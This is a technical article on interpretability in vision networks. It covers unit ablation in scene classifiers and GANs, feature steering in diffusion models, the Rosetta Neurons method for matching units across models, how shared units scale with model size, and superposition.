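Bau and colleagues set units in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and tested how well it could still tell one type of scene from all the others. They balanced the test so that guessing would be right half the time.

For ski resorts, the four units whose individual removal lowered accuracy the most were those for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the accuracy after removing whole groups.

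| Units removed (of 512) | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network can barely recognise one, but its accuracy over all scenes is almost unchanged. With only those 20 units, it still recognises most ski resorts but little else. The same is true of other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

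Some of this damage is expected, because Bau and colleagues chose the units whose removal did the most damage. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the damage on different ones, so the ranking isn't just fitted to the test photographs. The units' labels are more informative, because the ranking didn't use them, yet the top four are things a person would look for in a picture of a ski resort. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to match a concept more closely than units important to one class or none.

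Changing the photograph instead of the units gave similar results. An adversarial attack alters the pixels too slightly for a person to see, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, at places where the picture had none of these. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the correct class or to the false one. The attacked photograph still contains trees, but the classifier's answer changes with the activity of the tree unit.

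### Do the two tree units have the same role?

In the classifier, activity in a tree unit is evidence for "ski resort", which the model combines with evidence from snow, mountains and houses. In the generator, it works more like an instruction to draw a tree, and the door experiment shows that later layers can override such instructions. If units must have the same causes and effects to have the same causal role, these units do not, because the image causes the unit's activity in the classifier and results from it in the generator.

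The more useful test is whether changing the unit changes how its network handles trees and leaves most other things unchanged. The generator's tree units pass as a group, because ablating them shrinks the trees but leaves the buildings intact. The classifier's tree unit passes in part. Removing it lowers accuracy on ski resorts, where trees are a helpful clue, but this doesn't prove that the unit detects trees. If it responded to dark green texture instead, removing it could lower that accuracy just as much.

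Bau and colleagues also chose the units differently in the two experiments. They selected the generator's units by their overlap with trees, and the classifier's by how much switching them off impaired recognition of a scene. A fairer comparison would pair units, one from each network, that respond to the same regions of the same images, and then switch off each in its own network. This would test whether the units play the same causal role about as closely as is possible for two networks that run in opposite directions.

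### Steering diffusion models with learned directions

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs, and it wasn't obvious that these findings would carry over to them. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues speculate that units matter less in a diffusion model because each denoising step starts from a noisy image that already determines most of the result. A unit would then adjust the image rather than generate part of it.

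Most later experiments intervene on the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, instead of on units. In symbols, a layer's output $h$ at each position is roughly a sum of such directions $f_j$ with strengths $s_j$:

$$h\approx\sum_j s_j f_j,\qquad \text{with most } s_j=0$$

Each vector $f_j$ is a feature. Adding a multiple of it at some positions turns the feature on there, and subtracting it turns the feature off. This is like inserting and ablating units, except that one feature usually changes many units at once.

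In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) switched features off and on in SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can produce an image in one step. They compare their interventions to those of *GAN Dissection*. In their main test, they generate two images from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, for example "a pig with big eyes" and "a bunny with big eyes". They then generate the bunny image again, inserting the features that were most active on the pig and subtracting features of the bunny. A good intervention makes the result fit the pig prompt better while changing the original bunny image as little as possible.

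Over nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, its colour or the background, sparse-autoencoder features gave a better trade-off than individual neurons in every category except deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture. The neurons still had an effect, and transferring more or fewer of them covered a good range of the trade-off. This counts against the idea that units in diffusion models only touch up the image, at least for a model with very few steps. The simplest method, copying the whole activation from the pig region without splitting it into features, was also highly effective. Much of the control therefore comes from changing the right layer at the right place, while the autoencoder's features make it possible to identify what was changed.

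Surkov and colleagues also found that features in one part of the network are good for editing local details, but only where the context is relevant, much as doors fail to appear in the sky. The features also work beyond one-step generation, in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and in the ordinary SDXL model, which takes many steps, without retraining the autoencoders.

Diffusion models generate an image over many steps, so the effect of an intervention depends on when it is made as well as where. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled the features by their overlap with segmented objects, much as in dissection, and tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by turning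 its features up there and down elsewhere. This worked early in the process but failed from the middle onwards, when the layout was already settled. One late attempt turned a teacup into a book but left the large book where it was. Style changes, such as a cartoon look, worked only in the middle.

The early interventions had to be strong, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect this is because information bypasses them through skip connections, which carry the output of early layers directly to late ones. If so, a weak effect in a network with skip connections doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to avoid this problem, and *D-Scope* (2026) intervenes on single features in these models.

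In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single dictionary for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps. To remove a concept, they found the ten features per block that best separate prompts with the concept from matching prompts without it, and suppressed those features throughout. This worked for most of the 16 concepts they illustrate. A detector had found nudity in 139 images, and after the intervention it found nudity in only one of them.

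When trees were removed from the church generator's images, a plausible building appeared in their place. When Lei and Yao suppress a horse or a motorcycle, by contrast, a person may appear instead, often with the shape or position of the original object. They attribute this to the early steps, which fix the coarse layout before the later ones fill it in. Removing a green truck left green in the background.

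Learned directions aren't always specific to one object, either. One of Lei and Yao's features is among the ten most important for each of cats, dogs and horses, and is active on the animal's body in all three. Suppressing it to remove horses can therefore also affect cats. Styles are spread across even more features. Raising the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 per block weakened the styles of Monet and Van Gogh but didn't fully remove them, much as the chairs in the conference rooms shrank but stayed.

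The measured effects are sometimes small. Olson and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion through its text encoder, which turns the prompt into the vectors that guide the image. They used CLIP to score how well the steered images matched a caption. The images scored 0.216 against the original prompt and 0.228 against the prompt with the intended attribute added. The paper doesn't report how unsteered images scored against the longer prompt, so part of this gain could come from the extra word. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, was substantially harder to steer.

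The central result from GANs carries over to diffusion models. Variables inside the generator cause particular objects to appear, and context limits their effects. But most of the successful interventions use directions that a second network has learned, and *One-Step is Enough* is the only one of these studies that compares them with single neurons. That study supports a causal role for units in diffusion models, though a weaker one than the tree units in the church generator appeared to have.

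## Matching units across models by correlation

The living-room generator has 65 sofa units, so the label alone doesn't show which of them matches a given sofa unit in a classifier. A researcher can narrow the choice by running both networks on the same images and looking for units whose activation maps are correlated.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of a unit's values $a_u(x,p)$ over all images and positions, then for units $u$ and $v$ in two different networks

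$$\rho(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,p}\frac{a_u(x,p)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{a_v(x,p)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $N$ is the number of images times the number of positions in each. The result is 1 if one unit's values are a rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The rescaling matters because a unit with values between 0 and 2 may do the same thing as a unit with values between 0 and 200. Unlike IoU, correlation needs no threshold, so weak activations count too.

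### Convergent learning in classifiers

Matching units by correlation is simplest to try on networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type classifiers on ImageNet, which all reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.6% and 58.9%. To find out whether the networks had also learned the same features, which is what "convergent learning" means, Li and colleagues correlated the units of each layer with those of the same layer in another network, over the whole validation set.

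Some units had a near-perfect counterpart, but many had none. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and then fell to 75% in the fifth. These networks had the same architecture, photographs and labels, so one would expect a generator and a classifier to share even less. (The comparison stayed within layers, however, so a unit's real partner may sometimes have been one layer up or down.)

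The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain why some units have no match in the other network. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Part of the explanation is that networks divide the same features among their units differently. In the second layer, a weighted sum of an average of 2.5 units predicted a unit in the other network almost as well as the whole layer did.

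Li and colleagues tried two rules for matching units. One gives each unit its most correlated partner, even if several units share the same one. The other pairs all units one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as high as possible. Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and the other five, so one-to-one matching would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a later remedy called soft matching, which lets each unit divide its weight among several partners.

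### The Rosetta Neurons algorithm

*Rosetta Neurons* extends the idea to generators. There is no reason why a generator's fifth layer should correspond to the fifth layer of a classifier, so the method compares units from all layers, using images that the generator produces:

1. Feed $n$ random noise vectors to the generator. Save the images and the activation maps of every unit.
2. Feed the images to a recognition network and save its activation maps.
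3. For each pair of units, one from each network, enlarge the coarser map to the size of the finer one and compute the correlation over all images and positions.
4. Keep the pair only if each unit is among the other's $K$ most highly correlated partners. Dravid and colleagues use $K=5$.
5. Do the same with other recognition networks and the same generator. Keep only the generator units that have a partner in every one of them.
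6. Match the generator's units with one another in the same way, and merge those that match into one concept.

(The formulas in *Rosetta Neurons* are loose in two places. The printed correlation lacks the division by $N$, and the rule for "nearest" neighbours picks the smallest values, although it has to mean the highest correlations. Dravid and colleagues wrote out both correctly in 2026.)

Step 4 does most of the filtering. Suppose a generator has three units, $g_1$ to $g_3$, and a classifier has three, $d_1$ to $d_3$, with these correlations:

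| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $g_2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| $g_3$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

With $K=1$, two units match only if each is the other's best partner. Units $g_1$ and $d_1$ match, as do $g_3$ and $d_2$, although the correlation between $g_3$ and $d_2$ is only 0.40. The best partner of $g_2$ is $d_1$, with a correlation of 0.80, but they don't match because $d_1$ has a better partner in $g_1$. One-to-one matching would instead pair $g_2$ with $d_3$, despite their correlation of 0.15, because that gives the highest total correlation.

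Discarding $g_2$ may be a mistake, because it probably responds to much the same thing as $g_1$, and networks often have such duplicates, as the 65 sofa units show. A larger $K$ allows duplicates to be kept. With $K=2$, the pair of $g_2$ and $d_1$ is kept, but so are two weak pairs with correlations of 0.30 and 0.25. With thousands of units per network, $K=5$ is still fairly strict, and step 6 then collects the duplicates. However, no step sets a minimum correlation, so a pair only has to correlate more strongly than the pairs it is compared with.

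A less visible weakness of step 5 is that it never compares two recognition networks with each other. Their units join the same concept because each of them matches the same generator unit. If both correlate with that unit at $r$, their correlation with each other can be as low as $2r^2-1$. For $r=0.9$ this is 0.62, but for $r=0.7$ it is slightly below zero. *Rosetta Neurons* doesn't report how strongly its matched units correlate, so it's hard to know how closely the units within one concept agree. The dictionary also omits any feature that the generator lacks, even if all five recognition networks share it.

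### Eight models and about fifty concepts

Dravid and colleagues matched five recognition networks with three kinds of GAN.

| Model | Output | Training images | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | description | ImageNet | class labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | description | ImageNet | agreement between crops |
| DINO-ViT | description | ImageNet | agreement between crops |
| MAE | description | ImageNet | restoring hidden patches |
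| CLIP-ResNet50 | description | web images | captions |
| BigGAN | image | ImageNet | discriminator |
| StyleGAN2 | image | LSUN cats or LSUN horses | discriminator |
| StyleGAN-XL | image | ImageNet | discriminator |

DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and MAE is the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues. The three ResNet50s are convolutional networks, while DINO-ViT and MAE are vision transformers. StyleGAN-XL is the least independent generator because its training uses pretrained classifiers.

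The method typically found about 50 concepts per dataset from 1,600 generated images. For StyleGAN-XL, Dravid and colleagues show a separate dictionary for each of several ImageNet classes, such as churches, espresso and Briard dogs. The dictionary for the tench, a fish that mostly appears in the hands of an angler, includes the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

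These concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the images and decide what each one represents. The images can be ambiguous, as with one concept in the cat generator that was active on a red hat and could have represented either "red" or "hat". To find out which, Dravid and colleagues started from several random noise vectors and adjusted each until the unit's map matched the same target. The resulting images shared the colour but not the hat.

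The published version of *Rosetta Neurons* gives the positions of the matched units for four concepts. StyleGAN2's unit for red is in layer 9, while the matching units in the two transformers are in layers 0 and 1. The units for the other three concepts are in layers 5 and 6 of StyleGAN2 and in layers 6 to 11 of the transformers. This agrees with the dissection results, in which colour units were close to the pixels in both kinds of network. Four hand-picked examples aren't much evidence, but the matching procedure didn't use layer positions, so the result could easily have been different.

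A transformer of the size used here has 36,864 MLP units (12 layers of 3,072), so even if each of the fifty concepts stood for ten units, the dictionary would cover less than 2% of the network. This is partly by design, because a unit must have a match in all five recognition networks through the same generator. *Rosetta Neurons* supports the claim that a small number of units recur across networks, but summarizing this as "different networks learn the same units" would be badly misleading.

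### Rebuilding and editing images with the matches

If the matches are real, a recognition network's response to a picture should help to find the same picture in the generator. Finding the noise vector $z$ from which a generator will produce a given image is called inversion. Dravid and colleagues feed the image $x$ to the recognition network and then adjust $z$ by gradient descent to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(j,k)\in M}\rho\big(G_j(z),\,D_k(x)\big)-\alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

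Here $M$ is the set of matched pairs, $G_j(z)$ is the map of the generator's unit, and $D_k(x)$ is the map of the unit matched to it. The formula compares these maps rather than pixels. The correlation $\rho$ is now computed over the positions in this one image, using the means and variances from the matching stage. The last term discourages extreme values of $z$.

For the main numerical test, they added this score to an ordinary inversion method for StyleGAN-XL. On its own, that method minimises only a perceptual loss, which is the difference between two images' features in a recognition network. They inverted 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, five from each class. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS is itself a perceptual distance.

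| Guidance | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP-ResNet50 matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all five networks | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

The best PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 17% of the brightness range, down from 20%, so the reconstructions improve but remain poor. Using all five networks isn't better on every measure, since the CLIP matches alone give the lowest LPIPS.

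The test provides evidence beyond correlation. Dravid and colleagues found the matches on generated images, but in this test the matches also work on photographs. The recognition units also carry information that the generator can use, which would be unlikely if they had matched only by coincidence in 1,600 images. But the table doesn't include results for randomly paired units, or for pairs that narrowly failed to qualify as matches. Dravid and colleagues think the guidance helps because it acts directly on the generator's early layers and constrains the layout, which keeps the search away from bad solutions. If so, any units that carry rough layout might work nearly as well, even if they aren't each other's closest match.

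The dog-to-cat experiment is more striking. Dravid and colleagues matched units on images from a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats. They then gave the recognition networks photographs of dogs and searched for generated cat images with the same activation maps. The resulting cats had the poses of the dogs, because the matched units include ones for noses, ears and contours. The procedure also worked with sketches and cartoons. If the matches only reflected some peculiarity of generated cats, they should have failed on dogs. However, the pictures are selected examples, and *Rosetta Neurons* reports no numbers for this experiment, including how often the procedure fails.

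The matched units can also be used to edit images. To shift an image sideways, one shifts the maps of the matched units and searches for a $z$ that reproduces them. Enlarging and cropping the maps zooms in. To remove something from the image, one picks the unit or two that correspond to it and sets their maps to their lowest value before searching. Dravid and colleagues used this method to empty a glass of beer, take the food off a plate and remove trees from a landscape.

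These edits provide stronger evidence about what the generator's unit does than a correlation does. Gradient descent often finds unintended solutions, and it could have found an image in which the unit is inactive but the beer remains. However, the search changes the generator's input noise rather than the unit directly, so the edits don't isolate the unit's effect. They also don't show whether the recognition network uses its own beer unit to recognise beer, because that unit was used only to select the generator's unit.

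To find out, one would have to switch off the matched units in the classifier too. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes a test of this kind for language models, which sets matched neurons to zero in one condition and unmatched control neurons to zero in the other. *Rosetta Neurons* provides the matched pairs needed to run such a test on a generator and a classifier.

### How many matches would chance produce?

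*Rosetta Neurons* has no chance baseline, and mutual matches can easily arise by chance. The pair with the highest correlation in the table is always mutual, so any two networks have at least one. If the correlations were independent random numbers and $K=1$, a given pair would be the highest in both its row and its column with probability $1/(N_1+N_2-1)$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of units in the two networks. Two networks with three units each would have 9/5 = 1.8 mutual pairs on average, and the toy example above had two. For two large networks of equal size, about half of all units would have a mutual partner.

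Many units in the same network resemble one another, so their correlations are not independent and the true number could be far lower. Requiring a partner in all five recognition networks lowers it further, while using $K=5$ raises it. The net effect can't be determined by reasoning alone.

Dravid and colleagues justify the filter with a result from image matching. In *Best-Buddies Similarity* (2016), Oron, Dekel and colleagues search for a patch of one image in another by treating both as sets of points and counting the pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours, or "best buddies". Background points with no counterpart stay unmatched. They argue that two points are most likely to be best buddies if they come from the same distribution. But their proof covers only points drawn independently on a line, and they note that best buddies may not be semantically correct matches. The argument is therefore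 a good reason to try the filter on units in a network, but it offers little support beyond that.

A strong correlation doesn't have to come from learning. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found the best one-to-one pairing between the units of two trained classifiers, then did the same for two untrained networks. The untrained networks matched better at all but the narrowest widths. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that networks don't converge on a single set of units. But they averaged over all units, so a few units in the trained networks could still match well, which is all that the argument in *Rosetta Neurons* requires.

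*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful baseline. The study compared five language models that differed only in their random seeds, over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, the researchers took the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted the highest correlation it reached after they randomly mixed the neurons within each layer of that other model. If the mixtures match just as well, the layers share information but the individual neurons aren't special. This is the same idea as rotating AlexNet's last layer before dissecting it.

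When averaged over the other four networks, the difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 and about 4% of neurons in the small one. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons usually had a clear interpretation. They acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, but the result makes a small shared core look plausible, since these networks differed only in their random seed and still had very few matching neurons.

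For vision models, Dravid and colleagues added baselines with untrained networks and scrambled inputs in 2026 and found few matches by chance. Most of the 2023 matches are therefore probably genuine too, although they come from different networks, a different $K$ and far fewer images. The evidence is also narrower than eight models might suggest. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, an audit of dozens of vision models, reports that studies in this field typically use a handful of models, one dataset and one measure of alignment. The original *Rosetta Neurons* study fits this description, except that it used several datasets.

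### A tongue unit without a tongue

Even a genuine match can be mislabeled. One concept in the Briard dictionary looks like "tongue", but in one generated image the dog's tongue isn't visible, and the units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 are still both active where it would normally be. Dravid and colleagues cite this as an example of the risk that the method finds spurious correlations. Tongues appear in predictable surroundings, so a unit can respond to the surroundings instead.

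This is more a problem for the label than for the match. The two units respond alike even where the label is wrong, as one would expect if they compute the same thing and it isn't quite "tongue". They might detect the lower part of an open mouth, or the place where a tongue tends to be. Two units that both detected tongues, but in different ways, would be less likely to make the same mistake. But the example also shows how little a list of 50 named concepts can establish about what the units respond to. Separating a tongue from its surroundings would require testing the units on otherwise similar pictures of dogs with and without visible tongues.

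### Where the method failed

Two GANs can't be compared directly, because correlating their units requires a common image. Any number of recognition networks can process the same photograph, but it isn't straightforward to make two GANs generate the same image. Units in BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL can therefore be linked only through a recognition network that matches both. As a result, the method can't show whether two generators share features that recognition networks lack, which they might if generating and recognising images require different features.

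Dravid and colleagues also tried the method on diffusion models in 2023, without success. They report no figures but conjecture that the noisy image entering each step matters more than any single unit.

A more mundane possible explanation is that a unit responds to different things in early and late steps, so a poor choice of step could hide matches that exist. Dravid and colleagues later found many matches in diffusion models that need only one step, as we would expect under either explanation.

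## How the number of shared units grows with model size

The networks in *Rosetta Neurons* share about fifty concepts, but they are small by current standards, and larger networks might share a different number. Larger networks have room for more features, which could increase the number of shared units, but they also have more ways to spread a feature over several units, which could reduce it. In their 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues counted the matches between one-step diffusion models and encoders at up to five sizes.

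### Counting the matches

Each generator produces 50,000 images, spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the encoder processes the same images. The matching works as it did in 2023, but with $K=1$, which keeps only pairs of units that are each other's best match. All the networks are transformers, and all the units are in their MLP layers.

| Generator | OpenCLIP encoder | DINOv2 encoder | Pixio encoder |
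|---|---|---|---|
| pMF, base | base | base | base |
| pMF, large | large | large | large |
| pMF, huge | huge | giant | huge |
| Sana, 1.6 billion parameters | bigG | – | 1 billion parameters |
| Flux.2 Klein, 4 billion parameters | EVA-02, 4.4 billion parameters | – | 5 billion parameters |

The generator at the three smaller sizes is pMF, from *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*. Sana and Flux.2 are text-to-image models.

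For each pair, Dravid and colleagues plotted the number of matches $|\mathcal R|$ against $x$, the average number of units in the two networks, and fitted a power law:

$$|\mathcal R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for all three families of encoder. An exponent of 1 would mean that the number of shared units grows in proportion to the size of the network. Because the measured exponents are below 1, larger networks have more shared units, but these make up a smaller fraction of the network.

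The networks range from about 40,000 units to about 600,000, a factor of 15. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared units grows by a factor of $15^{0.6}\approx 5.1$, so their share of all units falls to about a third of its starting value. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.7, the ends of the exponent's range, the share falls to 26% and 44% of its starting value. Parameters grow much faster than units because each unit in a wider network has more weights. They increase about 60-fold, from 80 million to 5 billion, while the number of shared units increases only about fivefold.

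Dravid and colleagues measured a drop in the fraction of neurons that are shared, to roughly a third. On their project page, they write that shared units "grow but vanish as a fraction of all neurons", but the fraction would vanish only if the same law held at every larger size.

The pattern was similar under a stricter count that kept only generator units with a partner in two encoder families at once, such as OpenCLIP and Pixio. The matched units in OpenCLIP are spread over the depth of the network, although the large model has a concentration of them in its early layers, so the growth doesn't come from one group of layers.

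### Controls for chance matches

If all correlations were independent random numbers, two networks of 40,000 units each would have about 20,000 matches by chance. The 2026 study has controls for chance matches, unlike the 2023 study.

One control applies the same procedure to untrained networks with random weights. Dravid and colleagues found few matches for any of three random seeds, and the number didn't rise systematically with size. The other control keeps the trained networks but shuffles the positions in one of them before computing the correlations, so that a unit's response to a patch of one image is compared with another unit's response to an unrelated patch. Each unit keeps the same values in a different order. This left about 20 to 100 matches, again with no clear trend with size.

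A larger pool of candidates therefore doesn't produce more matches by itself. The controls also show that the calculation with independent numbers badly overestimates the number of chance matches. Presumably, when the inputs don't correspond, many units have the same best partner, and that partner's own best match can be only one of them.

The shuffling may be a little too thorough, though, because it breaks up the layout of each image as well as the pairing of images. Suppose both networks have a unit that is active near the centre of every image, regardless of content. These two units would match on the real data but not after the shuffle, so they would look like a shared visual feature. Swapping whole images while leaving every patch in its place would show how many matches are of this kind.

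Raising $K$ for the OpenCLIP pairs gives more matches but leaves the exponent in a narrow range below 1. The number of images matters more than $K$. For the smallest OpenCLIP pair, the number of matched units levels off by 50,000 images, and the set hardly changes when the last images are added. The 1,600 images of the 2023 study were probably too few for a stable set.

The generated images may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the encoder. Dravid and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP and DINOv2, because both encoders can also process photographs. Generated images gave about 93% as many matches as photographs. Of all the matches found with either kind of image, about 80% were found with both. So for every 100 matches on photographs, about 86 also appear on generated images, along with about 7 new ones. The distortion is therefore modest, at least for the smallest encoders.

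### How firm is the power law?

The fitted lines have an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but with so few points this is not very strong evidence for a power law. If three sizes are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the exponent is 0.7 between the first two and 0.5 between the last two, a straight line fitted to the points also has an $R^2$ of 0.99, even though the growth is slowing down. The DINOv2 curve has only three points, which fit a power law but would also fit many other curves that bend gently.

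The OpenCLIP and Pixio curves have five points each, but the generator family changes between points. The first three points use pMF models, which work directly on pixels and were trained on ImageNet with a perceptual loss. The last two use Sana and Flux.2, which have a different architecture and were trained on different data. The largest encoder on the OpenCLIP curve also comes from a separate project, EVA-02. A rise in matches between the third and fourth points could therefore come from size or from any of these changes. The points stay close to a line, which is somewhat reassuring because a large effect of the generator family should appear as a jump. But a smaller effect could easily shift the exponent, and the only curve with a single generator family has three points.

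DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, is a clear exception. When Dravid and colleagues match it with the same generators, the number of shared units follows no clear scaling law and doesn't even rise consistently with model size. They point out that DINOv3's training adds constraints that push intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in training, and they suggest that this changes how features are arranged over units. This explanation may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. One could test it by training the same encoder with and without the constraints and counting the matches in each.

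If the explanation holds, the number of shared units depends on details of training that have little to do with whether a network generates or recognises images, so a researcher who wants to use shared units to study a new encoder can't assume it will have the expected number.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct reply as of early December 2026, so the scaling law for vision models is still based on one group's measurements.

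### Matched units become easier to interpret

Dravid and colleagues also compared matched and unmatched units. At each model size, they drew five sets of 100 matched units and five sets of 100 unmatched units from OpenCLIP. For each unit, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images with the highest average activation, along with heat maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. The feature could be a texture or a shape without an obvious name.

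As OpenCLIP grew, GPT-5.4 rated more of the matched units as monosemantic and fewer of the unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models matched with it showed the same two trends. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

Selection alone can't explain the effect, although matched units do make up a smaller share of larger networks. Suppose the units of a small and a large network were equally interpretable overall, and matching selected the best 9% in the small network and the best 3% in the large one. The matched units would then be more interpretable in the large network, but the unmatched units would be slightly more interpretable too, because they would include the next-best 6%. The unmatched units actually measured were less interpretable in larger networks.

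Dravid and colleagues used random units from the smallest OpenCLIP encoder to test whether GPT-5.4 is a good judge. For each unit, they showed GPT-5.4 the usual 20 images, then ten new ones without heat maps. Five of the new images were those that activated the unit most after the first 20, and the other five came from the half of the collection that activated it least. GPT-5.4 had to pick out the ones that activate the unit. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, it found about 3.5 of the five active images and wrongly picked about 0.5 of the inactive ones.

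So GPT-5.4 does learn something about what a unit responds to, but the polarization result relies on a slightly different ability, judging whether a unit is monosemantic. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, GPT-5.4 could pass the test by recognising a new cat and a new car, without making that judgment. The test also covers only the smallest encoder, while the polarization result is a trend across sizes.

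GPT-5.4 labels fewer units monosemantic as the number of images it is shown rises from 2 to 50, although the gap between matched and unmatched units stays about the same. Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's highest activations are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour, so "monosemantic" here means only that the images that activate the unit most strongly look coherent.

The best independent evidence for a link between being shared and being interpretable comes from Zhou and Klindt (2026). *Complete or Sparse* compares four recognition networks (two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a small DINOv2). For each unit, it computes an automatic interpretability score and the unit's highest absolute correlation with any unit in another network. In all twelve ordered pairs of networks, the more interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts. This result doesn't depend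 on GPT-5.4 or the mutual-match rule. But the study included no generators and didn't vary network size, so no one else has yet tested the polarization itself.

### Superposition and the units without a match

Most units have no match, either because the networks represent mostly different things or because superposition mixes the same features differently in each.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* works out how much this lowers a correlation. Suppose that one network has a unit for a single feature, while the closest unit in the other network mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally. The correlation between the two is

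$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The correlation is 0.71 when one unit is a mixture of two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. It can be lower when both units are mixtures. For example, a unit for features 1 and 2 and a unit for features 2 and 3 correlate at only 0.5, even though both networks represent all three features.

Small artificial networks show that training can produce such differences. In one experiment, pairs of networks with 8, 16 or 32 units learned to reconstruct 64 features, each of which was usually absent. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random seed. With 32 units, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, but they mixed them differently, and almost every unit correlated below 0.5 with every unit in the other network. A sparse autoencoder trained on each network separated many of the features again. The matching score then rose sharply for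 the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, which had fewer features in common.

The evidence from real networks is more mixed. The same study used pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, again differing only in their seed, and matched autoencoder features instead of units. The score rose in both transformer layers tested and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but fell in a middle layer. Perhaps features in the middle layer are already fairly separate, so the autoencoder's errors do more harm than good. An autoencoder might also create similarities that weren't there before, and the study acknowledges that it can't check how a real network's features are arranged.

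Superposition can make two networks with only some features in common look more alike than two networks with identical features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulations where the pair with identical features packed them into fewer units. So the shrinking share of matched units isn't evidence that larger generators and encoders have less in common. They may have more features in common, with a smaller share of those features visible in single units.

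### A budget for clean features

Dravid and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical model of why the number of matches should follow a power law. They suppose that a network has more features to represent than units, and that the features differ in importance. The feature of rank $r$ has importance

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1$$

where importance means how much the network's loss improves if it can read that feature cleanly. With $\beta=2$, the tenth feature matters a hundredth as much as the first.

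Each feature's isolation score $s_r$ is based on the unit most devoted to that feature. It is the variance in that unit due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. At $s_r=1$ the feature accounts for half of the unit's variance, and at $s_r=4$ it accounts for 80%.

This score determines how well two networks will match. After rescaling, the unit in one network is $z+\epsilon$ and the unit in the other is $z+\epsilon'$, where $z$ is the shared feature with variance 1. The interference terms have variances $1/s$ and $1/s'$. If the two networks mix in other features independently, the only thing the units have in common is $z$, and so their correlation is

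$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

The formula gives 0.5 when $s=s'=1$ and 0.8 when $s=s'=4$. The earlier result, $1/\sqrt n$, is the special case where one unit is pure ($s'$ is infinite) and the other mixes $n$ features equally ($s=1/(n-1)$).

The network then has to decide how to spend its limited room. Dravid and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

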